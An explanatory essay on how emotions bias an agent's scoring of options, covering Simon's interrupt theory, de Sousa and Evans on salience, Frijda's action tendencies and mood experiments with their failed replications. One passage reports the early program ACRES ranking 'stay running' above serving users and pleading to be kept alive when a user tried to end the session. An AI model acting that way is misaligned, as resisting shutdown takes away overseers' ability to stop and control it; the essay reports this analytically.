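# How emotions bias the way an agent evaluates its actions

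## An emotion can command an action or change how actions are scored

Psychologists, neuroscientists and designers of artificial agents study how emotions affect decisions. Most Western thinkers long held that emotions make decisions worse, though David Hume and a few others disagreed. In 1967 Herbert Simon, an economist and early artificial intelligence researcher, argued that any agent with limited time and attention needs something that serves the same function as emotions. People who accept this can still disagree about what that function is.

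On the *direct-causation view*, a frightened animal runs because fear makes it run. On the *evaluation-bias view*, fear makes the animal give danger more weight when it compares its options, so it often chooses to run. The two views predict different behavior only when the animal also has a reason to stay. Gros (2021), in *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences*, supports the evaluation-bias view and denies that the core task of an emotion is causation of the type "fleeing because one is afraid". He takes this point from a 2007 paper by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues.

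### Four steps from a situation to an action

An agent here is anything that chooses what to do, such as a person, rat, robot or program. It can get from a situation to an action in four steps.

1. It proposes candidates. A candidate is usually an action, but it can also be a plan, a strategy or a model of the world that the agent compares with others.
2. It predicts what each candidate would lead to.
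3. It gives each candidate a score. This step is *evaluation*.
4. It selects one, normally the candidate with the highest score.

Other models divide the process differently. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* describes a popular model with only two stages, valuation and action selection. *Decision-making and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* lists five because it includes what happens after the choice, when the agent rates the outcome and learns from it. It is uncertain how well any of these models matches what a brain does. The four steps are mainly useful for asking where an emotion affects the process.

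An emotion can affect any step of the evaluation. At step 1, fear can keep a candidate action off the list, so that an animal that has just seen a hawk never considers going to the far side of the meadow. At step 2, fear can change the prediction, so that the hawk seems more likely to strike. At step 3, it can change how much a predicted strike counts, and at step 4, how strictly the agent follows its scores.

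When an emotion commands an action, it triggers the behaviour directly, without the agent predicting or scoring anything. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of experiments, gives the textbook example, "fear triggers flight", and explains that time-tested responses to threat or loss reduce the need for thought. This is an advantage when a hawk is already diving, because an agent that stopped to score twelve escape routes could be caught before it used any of them.

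The same review then builds a general model of choice in which current emotions act mostly by changing how people evaluate their options, rather than by commanding an action. The model leaves out reflexes, such as jumping back from a loud blast. Almost nobody would dispute that reflexes work like commands, so the interesting cases are emotions that last long enough for the agent to compare options.

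An emotion can also make an agent ready for one kind of behaviour, such as approach or withdrawal, without specifying the exact action. Psychologists call this readiness an *action tendency*. In *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, Borotschnig (2025) proposes an architecture for artificial agents in which emotion-like signals influence the choice between broad policies such as "approach" and "flee". A separate step then turns "flee" into a concrete movement, for instance away from the source of the threat. Even an agent commanded to flee would have to pick a direction, so an emotion can command the policy while scoring determines the movement.

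### The basic formula

The simplest form of the evaluation-bias view fits on one line:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_i w_i(e)\, x_i(c)$$

Here $c$ is a candidate, the $x_i(c)$ are its predicted features (how much food, how much harm), and $w_i(e)$ is the weight on feature $i$ in emotional state $e$. Fear raises the weight on danger but doesn't change the predicted features.

An *emotional state* is a lasting internal condition, such as fear, identified by what triggers it and what it changes. Bryson argues in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* that the chemical states underlying emotions and drives persist in higher animals because they stop the animal from dithering between high-level goals. If the weights on its goals changed every second, an animal could set out for food, turn back for cover, set out again and end up with neither.

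The formula doesn't require the agent to feel anything. An emotional state can change the weights whether or not it is a *felt emotion*, meaning one the agent consciously experiences. Borotschnig makes no claim about experience, and Gros allows that artificial emotions could serve the same function as human ones without feeling the same. Psychologists tend to include more in the term "emotion". Lerner and colleagues' definition includes subjective feelings, along with bodily changes and action tendencies.

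The variable $e$ has to record which emotion the agent is in, because a single number for *valence*, which is how good or bad a state or signal is for the agent, would leave out too much. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, yet Lerner and colleagues report that frightened people see more risk than angry people do.

Researchers can measure the weights, at least in simple settings. *Negative affect influences the computations underlying food choice in bulimia nervosa* describes models that use people's choices and response times to estimate how heavily they weight a food's taste against its healthiness.

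### A worked example

An animal can forage in an open field or stay under cover. The field offers 8 units of food and an expected loss of 4 from predators. Cover offers 4 units of food and an expected loss of 1. Expected loss is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, in the same units as food. Each option's score is its food multiplied by one weight, minus its expected loss multiplied by another.

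| State | Weight on food | Weight on loss | Open field | Cover | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | 1 | 1 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Field |
| Afraid | 1 | 2 | 8 − 8 = 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 | Cover |
| Afraid and hungry | 3 | 2 | 24 − 8 = 16 | 12 − 2 = 10 | Field |

In the last row, the animal is as frightened as in the row above, but its hunger makes it go out anyway. A command to take cover would have kept it in, however hungry it was.

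The field scores higher than cover when $4h > 3f$, where $h$ is the weight on food and $f$ is the weight on loss. Fear only has to raise a calm animal's weight on loss above 4/3 to send it into cover. If fear doubles that weight, hunger has to raise the weight on food above 1.5 to bring the animal out again.

The numbers are invented, but engineers have built similar agents. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey of agents that learn by trial and error from reward, describes systems that track several needs, such as energy and water. Each need has a set point, and the agent's overall drive is the weighted sum of its distances from those set points. In one design, the weight on a need depends on that need's current level, which is roughly how hunger works in the table.

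"Bias" here means a systematic shift in the scores, which may or may not be an error. Suppose predators are twice as common as the animal believes. The true expected losses are then 8 and 2, so cover is the better choice, and the frightened animal gets it right while the calm one gets it wrong. If the original estimates were correct, the frightened animal's choice is one point worse than the calm one's. Volz and Hertwig (2016) claim that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that how reasonable their influence is depends on how well they fit the environment. An example of a poor fit, which Lerner and colleagues mention, is a person who is afraid of flying and drives instead, although driving kills more people over the same distance.

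Changing the weights saves work in a less obvious way. The frightened animal in the table does as much arithmetic as the calm one, but it doesn't have to work out from all its long-term prospects how much a unit of danger should count today. Gros argues that no agent can do that calculation by brute force, because the computing time needed to forecast a chaotic system grows exponentially as the forecast reaches further ahead. On this argument, the emotional weight replaces a calculation that the agent could not have done.

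### Other ways in

Instead of changing the weights, an emotion could add a fixed term to the scores of some candidate actions, which is one way to represent an action tendency. Suppose fear takes 2 points off any action in the open. The field drops from 4 to 2, cover stays at 3, and the animal hides, just as it did with the doubled weight. The two methods give different results when there are no predators. With 5 units of food in the field and 4 under cover, doubling the weight on loss has no effect, so the animal goes out. The fixed penalty still lowers the field's score to 3, below the 4 for cover, so the animal stays in.

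Fear might also change the animal's predictions. An expected loss of 4 could be a 10% chance of losing 40. If fear doubles the animal's estimate of that chance to 20%, and also doubles the estimated chance of harm under cover, the scores are the same as those in the "afraid" row. Watching the animal make this choice would not show whether fear had changed the probability or the weight. With people, researchers can ask how likely they think the harm is. Lerner and colleagues list both effects among those of current emotions, along with changes in how many aspects of a choice people consider, how steeply they discount the future, and which goals are active.

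An emotion can also shorten the list of candidate actions, which reduces the agent's work because it doesn't have to predict the outcomes of the excluded actions or score them.

Finally, the emotion can change how random the final selection is. A common rule picks each candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \cdot \text{score})$, so the agent sticks to its best candidate more often when $\beta$ is higher and explores more when it is lower. With the scores fixed at 4 and 3, the animal picks the field about 73% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, and about 52% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1. Arousal has this kind of role in Borotschnig's architecture, where it changes how decisive the agent is and how much it explores.

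Researchers can sometimes work out which of these routes an emotion took. *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states* describes experiments in which rats had to respond to an ambiguous cue as if it signalled either a good or a bad outcome. The experimenters fitted a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the animal responds. A drug that causes anxiety raised the threshold for the "optimistic" response, so the rats needed more evidence before making it. Some antidepressants moved the starting point so that the rats needed less evidence for the optimistic response, while others made it easier to classify the favourable cues as good. Counting optimistic responses would not distinguish these effects.

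### How to tell a command from a bias

If an emotion works by bias, behaviour should change with the options and the stakes even when the emotion stays the same. If the animal is as frightened as before and no hungrier, but the field holds 12 units of food instead of 8, the field now scores 12 − 8 = 4 against 2 for cover. A frightened animal that scores its options should then go out, while one whose fear commands an action should stay in cover.

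Researchers who study animal learning have long used a similar test. They train an animal to press a lever for food, then make the food less attractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. The animal then presses less, which wouldn't happen if the sight of the lever simply triggered pressing. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* explains this with a model in which the lever brings the food to mind, the food's value depends on whether the animal is hungry, and that value biases the animal's choice of action. This evidence is about hunger and habit, so it doesn't settle how fear works, but the same reasoning can be applied to fear.

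One problem with applying this test to emotions is that the stakes can change the emotion itself. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* describes an early learning agent, by Gadanho and Hallam, that becomes afraid when it collides with things but is less sensitive to collisions when it is hungry. A hungry agent could go out into the field even under a pure command system, because hunger had prevented the fear that would have triggered the command. The experimenter therefore needs to measure the fear independently of the behaviour.

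A very strong bias also looks like a command. If fear multiplied the weight on loss by 50, the weight on food would have to exceed 37.5 before the animal left cover, and an experimenter is unlikely to be able to make it that hungry. Fear that stops the animal from considering the field at all has a similar effect, because the animal won't respond to extra food there. Behaviour that changes with the stakes while the emotion stays constant is therefore good evidence against a simple command, but behaviour that doesn't change is compatible with either view. A defender of commands can add conditions to the command, such as "take cover unless the food is worth more than a certain amount", but with enough of these conditions it becomes a scoring rule.

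### Emotions the agent has and emotions it expects

The emotions discussed so far are current emotions, which the agent feels while it decides. An *anticipated emotion* is one the agent expects an action to bring and counts among the action's consequences. In the formula, a current emotion changes the weights $w_i$, while an anticipated emotion is one of the features $x_i$. For example, someone may calmly decline a parachute jump because she expects to be terrified on the way down.

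Lerner and colleagues illustrate current and anticipated emotions with a woman who is sad because her dog has died and who can have 50 dollars now or 100 dollars in a month. Her sadness is a current emotion, and it makes her more eager for immediate rewards. If it makes a dollar next month worth less than fifty cents to her now, she takes the 50. The pleasure she expects from either sum is an anticipated emotion, and it enters the comparison much as any other benefit would. Conventional theories of rational choice can include anticipated emotions fairly easily because they already allow an agent to care about how it will feel. They don't account for her grief over the dog, which has nothing to do with the money.

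Expected and current emotions affect each other. A person who expects a painful shock may be afraid now, and current sadness can make both sums of money look less enjoyable. There is some evidence that the brain separates having an emotional reaction from deciding how much it should count. Roberts, HajiHosseini and Hutcherson found that the reaction comes earlier and that the two processes are neurally distinct. People also differed in how flexibly they adjusted the weight they gave their emotional responses to suit the context, and those differences correlated only with the later process.

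## 1967 to 1987: emotion as an answer to limited time and attention

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that programs built to simulate human thinking had no emotions and pursued one goal at a time, whereas people nearly always act from several motives at once. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, agreed that this was true of existing programs but tried to show that the same kind of program could have emotions and several motives.

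Simon began by assuming that the central nervous system is a *serial processor*, which works on only a few things at once. He roughly estimated that in a tenth of a second, about the time the simplest reflex takes, it can affect around seven familiar symbols, such as digits or short words. Memorising a pair of nonsense syllables takes about 30 seconds, during which it can do little else. His evidence for serial processing was partly that people can attend to very few things at once. He also argued that if many parts of a mind worked in parallel and depended on one another, something would have to coordinate them, and that coordinator would itself be serial.

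A serial processor can follow a hierarchy of goals. To walk to the 1400 block, it alternates between a routine for walking one block and a routine for crossing the street until it arrives. It can also handle several goals without emotion, either by queuing them, so that it finishes looking for water before it looks for food, or by testing each option against several criteria. Simon's example of the second method is a gentleman whose dinner has to be roast beef that he obtained legally and eats with a knife and fork, in a dinner jacket.

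Queuing works if the agent's needs take up a small part of its time and each need arises well before it becomes critical. But an animal that finishes its meal before responding to a hawk may be killed. Simon concluded that the processor needs an interrupt system, which monitors for urgent needs almost continuously while the main work goes on and can make the processor set that work aside. He identified this system with emotion.

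Three kinds of event can set off the interrupt: a sudden or intense stimulus from outside, a bodily need such as hunger, and a memory or association that arouses anxiety. Hunger and thirst grow with the hours of deprivation and interrupt other activity when they cross a threshold.

The theory predicts that emotion fades as a situation becomes familiar. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled one can ride and talk with few interruptions and fewer signs of emotion. The prediction is less clear for dealings with other people. Someone who grows up among others learns to anticipate them, which should reduce interruptions, but also learns to notice more of their reactions, which should increase interruptions. Simon admitted that his theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. He also excluded some emotions, such as the intense feeling that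 music can produce, and said little about feelings beyond assuming that they result from bodily arousal.

### Priority without scores

Simon's interrupt comes before the first of the four steps from situation to action. It determines which problem the agent works on, and therefore which candidates it will propose. Suppose the animal in the earlier example is comparing the open field with cover when a hawk's shadow passes over it. The interrupt makes it drop the comparison and start getting away from the hawk. Simon does not say that an interrupt also changes the weight on food or on expected loss. He discusses choice by several criteria before he brings in emotion, and he says that a serial processor needs no special emotional mechanism to make such choices.

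So the paper is an argument about priority, and only its premise that time and attention are limited carries over to the evaluation-bias view. Parts of the paper are closer to the direct-causation view. In these parts, the interrupting stimulus helps determine which response takes over, from a startle to a trained soldier's drill on hearing aircraft approach.

One of Simon's predictions involves something like a score. He expected a very hungry rat to be harder to interrupt, and therefore to learn less about where in a maze it will be shocked. The strength of the rat's current goal counts against switching to a new one. But this comparison is between goals, and Simon gives emotion no role in scoring the different ways of reaching the chosen goal.

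### Which facts to consider

Even when an agent has settled on a goal, it knows far more than it can use in deciding how to reach that goal. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa asked how an agent can know that a piece of information is irrelevant without retrieving it first (the central passage is quoted in Majeed, *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*). He answered that emotions control *salience*, or what stands out in perception and reasoning. They limit the facts the agent considers, the inferences it draws and the options it seriously considers.

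De Sousa called this difficulty the philosophers' frame problem. The original frame problem came from artificial intelligence, where a program that recorded the effects of an action also needed a way to infer everything the action left unchanged.

Majeed identifies three reasons why reasoning alone might fail to determine what is relevant. Checking every stored fact would take too much effort. It could also take too long, as in Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that considers everything it knows while a bomb ticks beside it. Finally, there may be infinitely many possible inferences. Only the third reason makes the task strictly impossible. If the problem is effort or time, a rough shortcut might be enough, and it doesn't have to be an emotion.

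De Sousa compared emotions to perception, which knowledge doesn't always correct. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Majeed replies that emotions don't need this insulation from knowledge to make things salient, because they draw attention to things by representing them as good or bad. He thinks the insulation serves instead to stop the agent's beliefs from overriding the emotion. In his example, an aesthete who tries to appreciate beauty wherever she can is walking down a dark alley. However much she wants to admire the lamplight on the wet pavement, fear turns her attention to an unfamiliar noise.

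The scoring formula can include salience. If fear keeps the agent from considering feature $i$, the score is the same as if $w_i$ were zero, and the agent saves the work of predicting $x_i$. De Sousa's proposal is therefore closer than Simon's to the evaluation-bias view, although it concerns which features go into a score more than how much each one counts.

### Evans's search hypothesis

The philosopher Dylan Evans defended an "interruption theory" of emotion in his doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Emotion* (2000). In 2002 he restated de Sousa's idea as the *search hypothesis* that emotions limit the search through an action's possible consequences. He considered the frame problem a distraction and asked when an agent should stop listing consequences.

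Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, explains the hypothesis with a search tree. The possible actions form the first level, their consequences the second, the consequences of those the third, and so on. If there are ten possible actions and each entry leads to ten consequences, the third level has 1,000 entries. If fear left only three branches at every point, it would have 27. An agent that searches such a tree needs a strategy for choosing which branch to extend next and a test for whether it has found an acceptable option, and Evans claimed that emotions supply both.

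1. An agent could trace consequences indefinitely, but it has limited time in which to act.
2. It therefore has to leave most of the tree unexplored.
3. Reasoning can't choose which branches to leave out, because it would have to examine a branch to find out that it was irrelevant.
4. Emotions can make this choice without examining the branches.
5. So emotions are what allow agents to decide well in the time they have.

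The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is too strong, because an agent can look two steps ahead and then stop, without emotion and without examining the branches it skips. Simon's paper lists several ways to end a search, such as accepting the first option that is good enough, or taking the best one found when time runs out. He called the second "impatience", but a timer could do the same thing. To save the third premise, Evans would have to say that such rules often cut the wrong branches.

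Ransom adds that much of the cutting has nothing to do with emotion. Most people never consider commuting by private helicopter, however much they might enjoy it, because they don't have one. Some decisions also matter to people even when they don't feel much emotion about any of the consequences. And people watch horror films that frighten them and turn down cigarettes they would enjoy, so they don't simply go by how good or bad an option feels.

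She also finds that Evans doesn't explain how an emotion chooses the next branch. The agent could begin with the option that arouses the strongest emotion, but it would have to react to that option before working out its consequences. This is possible if experience has already marked the option as good or bad. Antonio Damasio had proposed in 1994 that *somatic markers*, learned bodily signals, do this. The test is easier to understand, because emotion does score candidates there. The agent drops an action if a consequence feels bad enough and chooses it if a consequence feels good enough. Evans had no measurements of such pruning, which psychologists began to study in human planning about ten years later.

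### Who detects what is relevant?

The main objection, which targets the fourth premise, is that an emotion can prune the tree of possible actions well only if something has already detected what matters. Seager makes a similar point about the General Problem Solver, an early program that pruned its tree with rules of thumb. To use such rules successfully, a program must be able to pick out the relevant sequences of actions and consequences from a huge number of pointless ones.

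Ransom applies the objection to emotions. A person making supper finds a knife useful, but the same knife frightens her when someone threatens her with it. Fear is a useful guide only when she is being threatened, so she has to recognise which situation she is in before the right emotion can arise. Ransom concludes that an agent can't use emotions to work out what kind of situation it is in. Once it knows, emotions may still help by reducing the number of actions and consequences it considers, but they are one rule of thumb among others.

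The best reply is that the agent only needs to detect a simple cue that accompanies relevance often enough, such as a looming shape or a sudden noise, rather than relevance itself. Natural selection can build in a response to the cue without the animal working out why the cue matters. People can also learn cues. De Sousa held that they learn which emotions suit which situations from early "paradigm scenarios". Majeed argues that biological and cultural evolution favour emotional biases that work reasonably well on the whole. In *Affect and Agent Control*, Scheutz and Sloman (2001) found that even a simple hunger state, which changed how strongly food attracted simulated agents, helped them in some set-ups but not in others.

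Cues that take little effort to process can also mislead. Majeed describes someone whose upbringing has left him jealous at the slightest possibility of infidelity. The jealousy directs his attention to possible signs of betrayal and damages the relationships he wants to keep.

Ransom thinks a version of this reply explains little about people. A rabbit runs from a swooping hawk whatever it was doing, but few things are so consistently bad for humans, and she regards the rabbit's flight as too much like a reflex to count as practical reasoning. This is a good objection to the view that cues could replace the recognition of context, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that perception recognises a threat and fear then limits what the agent thinks about. Whether that improves decisions depends on how often the cue is right and how much harm a mistake does, which none of these arguments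 establishes.

The reply from evolution also depends on emotions being at least roughly suited to picking out what matters. Vazard disputes this, arguing that tracking salience is not a function of emotions. If she is right, an emotion could still control attention, but it would not be malfunctioning when it directed attention to the wrong thing.

### Frijda's rival account

The psychologist Nico Frijda proposed the strongest alternative of the period in *The Emotions* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies three main traditions, which treat emotions as experiences, evaluations or motivations, and Frijda's theory belongs mainly to the third. He saw an emotion as above all an action tendency with *control precedence*, meaning that it can override whatever else the agent is doing.

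A frightened person may be unable to concentrate on a tax return even though none of the ways of filling it in is dangerous. Changed weights don't explain this, because doubling the weight on danger would leave the scores of those options as they were. Frijda's theory explains it through control precedence, in which the readiness to escape competes with the tax return for control. The evaluation-bias view can accommodate this by adding an interrupt like Simon's, but then changing scores is only part of what fear does.

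Frijda and his colleague Swagerman tested the theory in ACRES, a program that gave users access to a database. *Analysis of a model of emotions*, by Moffat, Frijda and Phaf, later examined how the program behaved. ACRES had six *concerns*, or lasting needs. In order of importance, they were to stay running, receive input quickly, receive accurate input, receive varied input, answer queries, and switch its debugging output on or off. When an event matched the condition attached to a concern, the program sent that concern's fixed reaction to its planner, which produced a message. A user who kept making the program wait would first lose the right to change the database and then the right to read it.

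In a sample session, the user repeatedly typed the command to switch debugging off, sometimes after a long pause. When he asked ACRES to name its last emotion, it printed "self-hatred" at 89%, "anger" at 88% and "disgust" at 79%. An internal monitor computed these labels, which are not evidence that the program felt anything. Later he typed the command to end the session, which ACRES required twice, and it printed a plea to let it live. When he typed the debugging command again, ACRES repeated the plea because staying running ranked above serving the user. Moffat and colleagues treat this as an example of control precedence.

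When a user quickly typed the same command over and over, ACRES praised his speed and complained about his lack of variety at the same time. It ranked its concerns by importance but didn't check whether the two messages made sense together. It had almost no memory, so it could switch from "angry" to "happy" within a minute. It couldn't treat some situations as more urgent than others, although urgency was the reason Simon had wanted an interrupt. Only importance separated its emotional concerns from its unemotional ones, and the cut-off, after the top four, was arbitrary.

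Moffat and colleagues proposed that all of an agent's concerns should be able to evaluate a plan while the planner is still building it. An employee who is furious with his boss could then say nothing because he also wants to keep his job. This adds scoring to a design that began with fixed reactions, and Frijda himself was one of the three who proposed the change. The proposal is still only weak evidence about animals or people, because it rests on one program, whose analysts drew up their initial requirements after it had been written.

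Moffat and colleagues also kept fast reactions in their revised design. The agent first tries its usual reaction to a concern, and an emotion arises only if that reaction fails or seems likely to fail. A hungry animal looks for food without emotion, then becomes angry or desperate when it can't find any. The emotion mobilises the whole system to deal with the problem. The agent then has to decide whether there is time to plan, which means estimating how long planning will take. Moffat and colleagues point out that often the only way to find out is to do the planning.

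## 1983 to 2004: experiments in which an emotional state changes the rating of the same option

If an emotional state changes how an agent scores its options, the same option should get a different rating when only the state changes. To test this, an experimenter has to produce the state with something unrelated to the option. Psychologists call such a feeling *incidental*, and they call a feeling that the option itself arouses *integral*. When someone is choosing a flat, a bad mood left over from an exam is incidental, and dislike of the dark kitchen is integral.

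Some of the first experiments of this kind were about attraction to other people. Schwarz and Clore recall in *Mood as Information* (2003) that Gouaux showed people happy and sad films in 1970, and that Griffitt and Veitch put people in a hot, crowded room in 1971. Both experiments tested whether a feeling affects attraction to someone beyond the effect of beliefs about that person. Clore wondered at the time why people didn't all fall in love with the paymaster if feeling good in someone's company was enough to cause attraction.

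Most of the later experiments with people also measured ratings or estimates. They can show that an emotional state changes evaluation, but not, on their own, that the changed evaluation affects what people do.

### Sad news and unrelated dangers

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read short newspaper stories and then estimate how many people die each year from each of a list of causes, such as heart attack. Those who had read about a tragic death gave higher estimates than those who hadn't, and a happy story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount.

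A story about one death gives almost no evidence of how many people die each year, so the readers had no good reason to change their estimates. Yet their estimates rose, and by about as much for dangers unrelated to the story as for those that resembled it. Johnson and Tversky had expected a story about a murder to raise estimates for murder more than for leukaemia, because it would remind readers of that particular danger.

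An estimate of yearly deaths is a prediction, so the sad story affected the second of the four steps from situation to action. The experiment doesn't show whether the readers also cared more about dying. Either way, an agent that used the higher estimates would give dangerous options lower scores.

Results like this had two main explanations. Gordon Bower and Alice Isen, working separately, had proposed that a mood makes memories of the same kind easier to retrieve, so a sad person estimating deaths would remember more of them. Alternatively, the feeling might affect the judgement directly.

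### Feelings as information

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested these explanations against each other in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In the first of two experiments, 61 undergraduates sat one at a time in a small, dark, soundproof room. They believed the experiment was about memory for sound. After they listened to short piano sequences, the experimenters asked them to spend a 25-minute wait describing in detail a happy or sad event from their own lives. They then rated how satisfied they were with their lives.

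Before this, the experimenters had told some of the students that the room made people feel tense and depressed, told others that it made people feel elated, and told the rest nothing about it. If moods work through memory, a student who has just described a sad event should rate her life low whatever she has heard about the room, because the sad memories are still fresh. If the feeling itself matters, a student who blames the room for her mood should disregard that mood when she rates her life.

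The students in a bad mood gave lower ratings on average, but this effect disappeared when they could blame the room for their mood. It became stronger when they believed the room should have cheered them up. Good moods raised the ratings whatever the students had heard. Schwarz and Clore explained this difference by proposing that people look for the cause of an unpleasant feeling more than for the cause of a pleasant one.

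In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people, either on the first two sunny days of spring or on rainy days several days into a spell of bad weather. She pretended to be calling from out of town. She didn't mention the weather to some people, asked others about it in passing, and told a third group that the study was about how weather affects mood. People were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but only when she hadn't mentioned the weather. As before, drawing people's attention to the cause of their mood changed the ratings only of those in a bad mood.

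Schwarz and Clore concluded that people often judge something by implicitly asking themselves how they feel about it. They can then mistake a feeling they already had for a reaction to the thing they are judging. This theory, *feelings as information*, can be written as an extra term in a score:

$$\text{rating} = \sum_i w_i x_i + r\,m$$

Here $m$ is the valence of the current mood, and $r$ is how relevant the person takes the mood to be. People treat whatever comes to mind as relevant by default, so $r$ is normally above zero. If they notice that the mood comes from the rain, $r$ falls to zero.

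The extra term saves work, because asking "how do I feel?" is easier than adding up one's health, friendships and prospects. But it can't help anyone choose between two options if it changes both by the same amount. In the earlier example, a calm animal scored the open field at 4 and cover at 3, so a mood that took 2 points off each would still leave the field ahead by 2 to 1. Such a mood matters more when someone accepts or rejects a single option, or sees one flat in a good mood and another in a bad one.

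The theory also predicts that moods spread to unrelated judgements more easily than emotions do. People are usually angry *about* something, so they know where the feeling came from. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect other judgements most after it has faded into an irritable mood that no longer has an obvious cause.

### Bigger samples and smaller effects

The weather experiment became famous, but later researchers couldn't find the effect in much larger samples. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) discusses an analysis that matched weather records to about 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey. In that analysis, weather had almost no effect on life satisfaction.

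The original effect was 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10. For comparison, the difference between people who have married in the past year and people who have been widowed is about 1.5 points. Simonsohn also calculated from the published statistics that the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.69, so the effect was about one standard deviation.

The experiment's small size helps explain how it could have produced such a large number. It divided 84 people between two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call, or about 14 people per group. With groups that small, a difference between two averages has to be about 1.3 points to be statistically significant. A real effect of 0.3 points would usually have gone unnoticed, and when it did reach significance, it would have looked at least four times its true size. With two groups of 45,000 people, a difference of about 0.02 points would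 be significant.

The Australian survey covered the whole year, while Schwarz and Clore had picked days on which they expected the weather to have a strong effect. Simonsohn replies that the original result came from low ratings on rainy days that followed other rainy days, not from the first sunny days of spring. A survey of a million Americans also found no larger effect on unusually cloudy or sunny days. The Australians had also answered many other questions before they rated their lives, and may already have attributed their mood to one of those. But the students in Illinois had been awake for hours before the phone call and had presumably made many other judgements too.

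Schwarz objected that the 1983 experiment was about misattributing moods and that the surveys didn't measure mood. This is a fair point about the feelings-as-information theory, since the weather might affect mood too little to test it, and Simonsohn agrees that the surveys don't disprove the theory. But they do undermine the weather experiment as evidence for it, because if rain doesn't lower life satisfaction, there is no effect for a question about the weather to correct.

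Yap and colleagues (2017) tested mood more directly in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*. In nine studies with larger samples than the original experiments, they found that mood had at most weak effects on life satisfaction.

Psychologists can probably change people's moods in the laboratory. *The Manipulation of Affect*, a meta-analysis of 874 samples and 53,509 participants, reports that such procedures change feelings by an average of 1.32 standard deviations. The changes may be less dramatic than that figure suggests, because the absolute change in mood is often small. After a "negative" procedure, people are often still in a slightly good mood, though less good than before.

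Ratings of life satisfaction may also be unusually hard to shift. The same person's ratings correlate at about 0.5 across periods of 5 to 12 years, which couldn't happen if people mostly reported their current mood. Someone who has often thought about whether her life is going well may already have an answer. She has none for a flat she has never seen, so her mood could affect that rating more, but the retests of life satisfaction don't show whether it does.

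### When a good mood lowers a rating

A better mood sometimes lowers a rating. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people sitting in a pleasant room rated their lives in general higher, but their housing lower, than people sitting in an unpleasant room. They apparently compared their own rooms with the one they were sitting in. In another experiment, people liked funny film clips more after an upsetting film than after a cheerful one.

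These results are a problem for the formula above, in which a good mood can only raise a rating. One way to keep the formula is to suppose that the pleasant room both improved people's mood and raised their standard for rooms. The higher standard would matter when they rated their housing but hardly at all when they rated their life in general.

Leonard Martin and his colleagues asked people how well a sad story had succeeded in making them sad, and people in a good mood thought it had done badly. Schwarz and Clore similarly reply that these people still took their good mood as a sign that the story was enjoyable, and so judged it a poor sad story. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any result can be explained afterwards unless the experimenter knows in advance which standard people will use.

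### The affect heuristic

Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, studied integral feelings. They proposed that people use their overall liking or disliking of something as a shortcut for judging it, and called this the *affect heuristic*. For example, people who like nuclear power will think its benefits are large and its risks small, while people who dislike it will think the opposite.

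People tend to rate technologies they consider very beneficial as low in risk, though there is no general reason why useful technologies should be safe. If anything, people have more reason to tolerate a dangerous technology when its benefits are large. Finucane and colleagues found that this inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit grew stronger when people had to answer quickly, as one would expect if people rely on liking as a shortcut when they can't work through the details.

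They also told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. People who learned that the benefits of nuclear power were high tended to think its risks were lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks.

The affect heuristic can make an agent count the same information twice. Suppose an option offers a benefit of 8 and an expected loss of 4, so it scores 4. The agent then learns that the benefit is 10, so the score should rise to 6. If the agent likes the option more as a result, and therefore lowers its estimate of the loss to 3, the score rises to 7 instead.

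People in this experiment learned something new about the option, so it wasn't held fixed as it was in Johnson and Tversky's. The experiment also doesn't establish that people used a feeling, because they could have stored an unemotional verdict, such as "nuclear power is good", and drawn both ratings from that. Time pressure would make such a verdict useful for the same reason. Johnson and Tversky's sad stories are better evidence for the role of feeling itself, since they gave readers no new facts about heart attacks from which to form a verdict.

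### Fear and anger are both unpleasant

Feelings as information and the affect heuristic mostly distinguish between good and bad feelings, so they imply that fear and anger, both unpleasant, should affect judgements in much the same way. Lerner and Keltner (2000) argued in *Beyond valence* that this leaves out too much, since a frightened leader and an angry one would presumably make different decisions.

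Lerner and Keltner's alternative starts from *appraisals*, the interpretations of a situation that give rise to an emotion. In the 1980s, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to remember emotional events and rate them on six dimensions. Lerner and Keltner simplified the results for fear and anger as follows.

| Dimension | Anger | Fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasantness | Low | Low |
| Certainty about what is happening | High | Low |
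| Control by people rather than circumstances | High | Low |
| Responsibility of others | High | Medium |
| Effort expected | Medium | High |
| Attention | Medium | Medium |

Lerner and Keltner proposed that an emotion makes people interpret later events the way they interpreted the event that caused it. They called this an *appraisal tendency* and expected it to last until the person had dealt with the original problem. Someone who is angry because a colleague broke a promise is more likely to see the next event, too, as predictable and as somebody's doing. They distinguished this change in interpretation from Frijda's action tendency, which is a readiness to do something.

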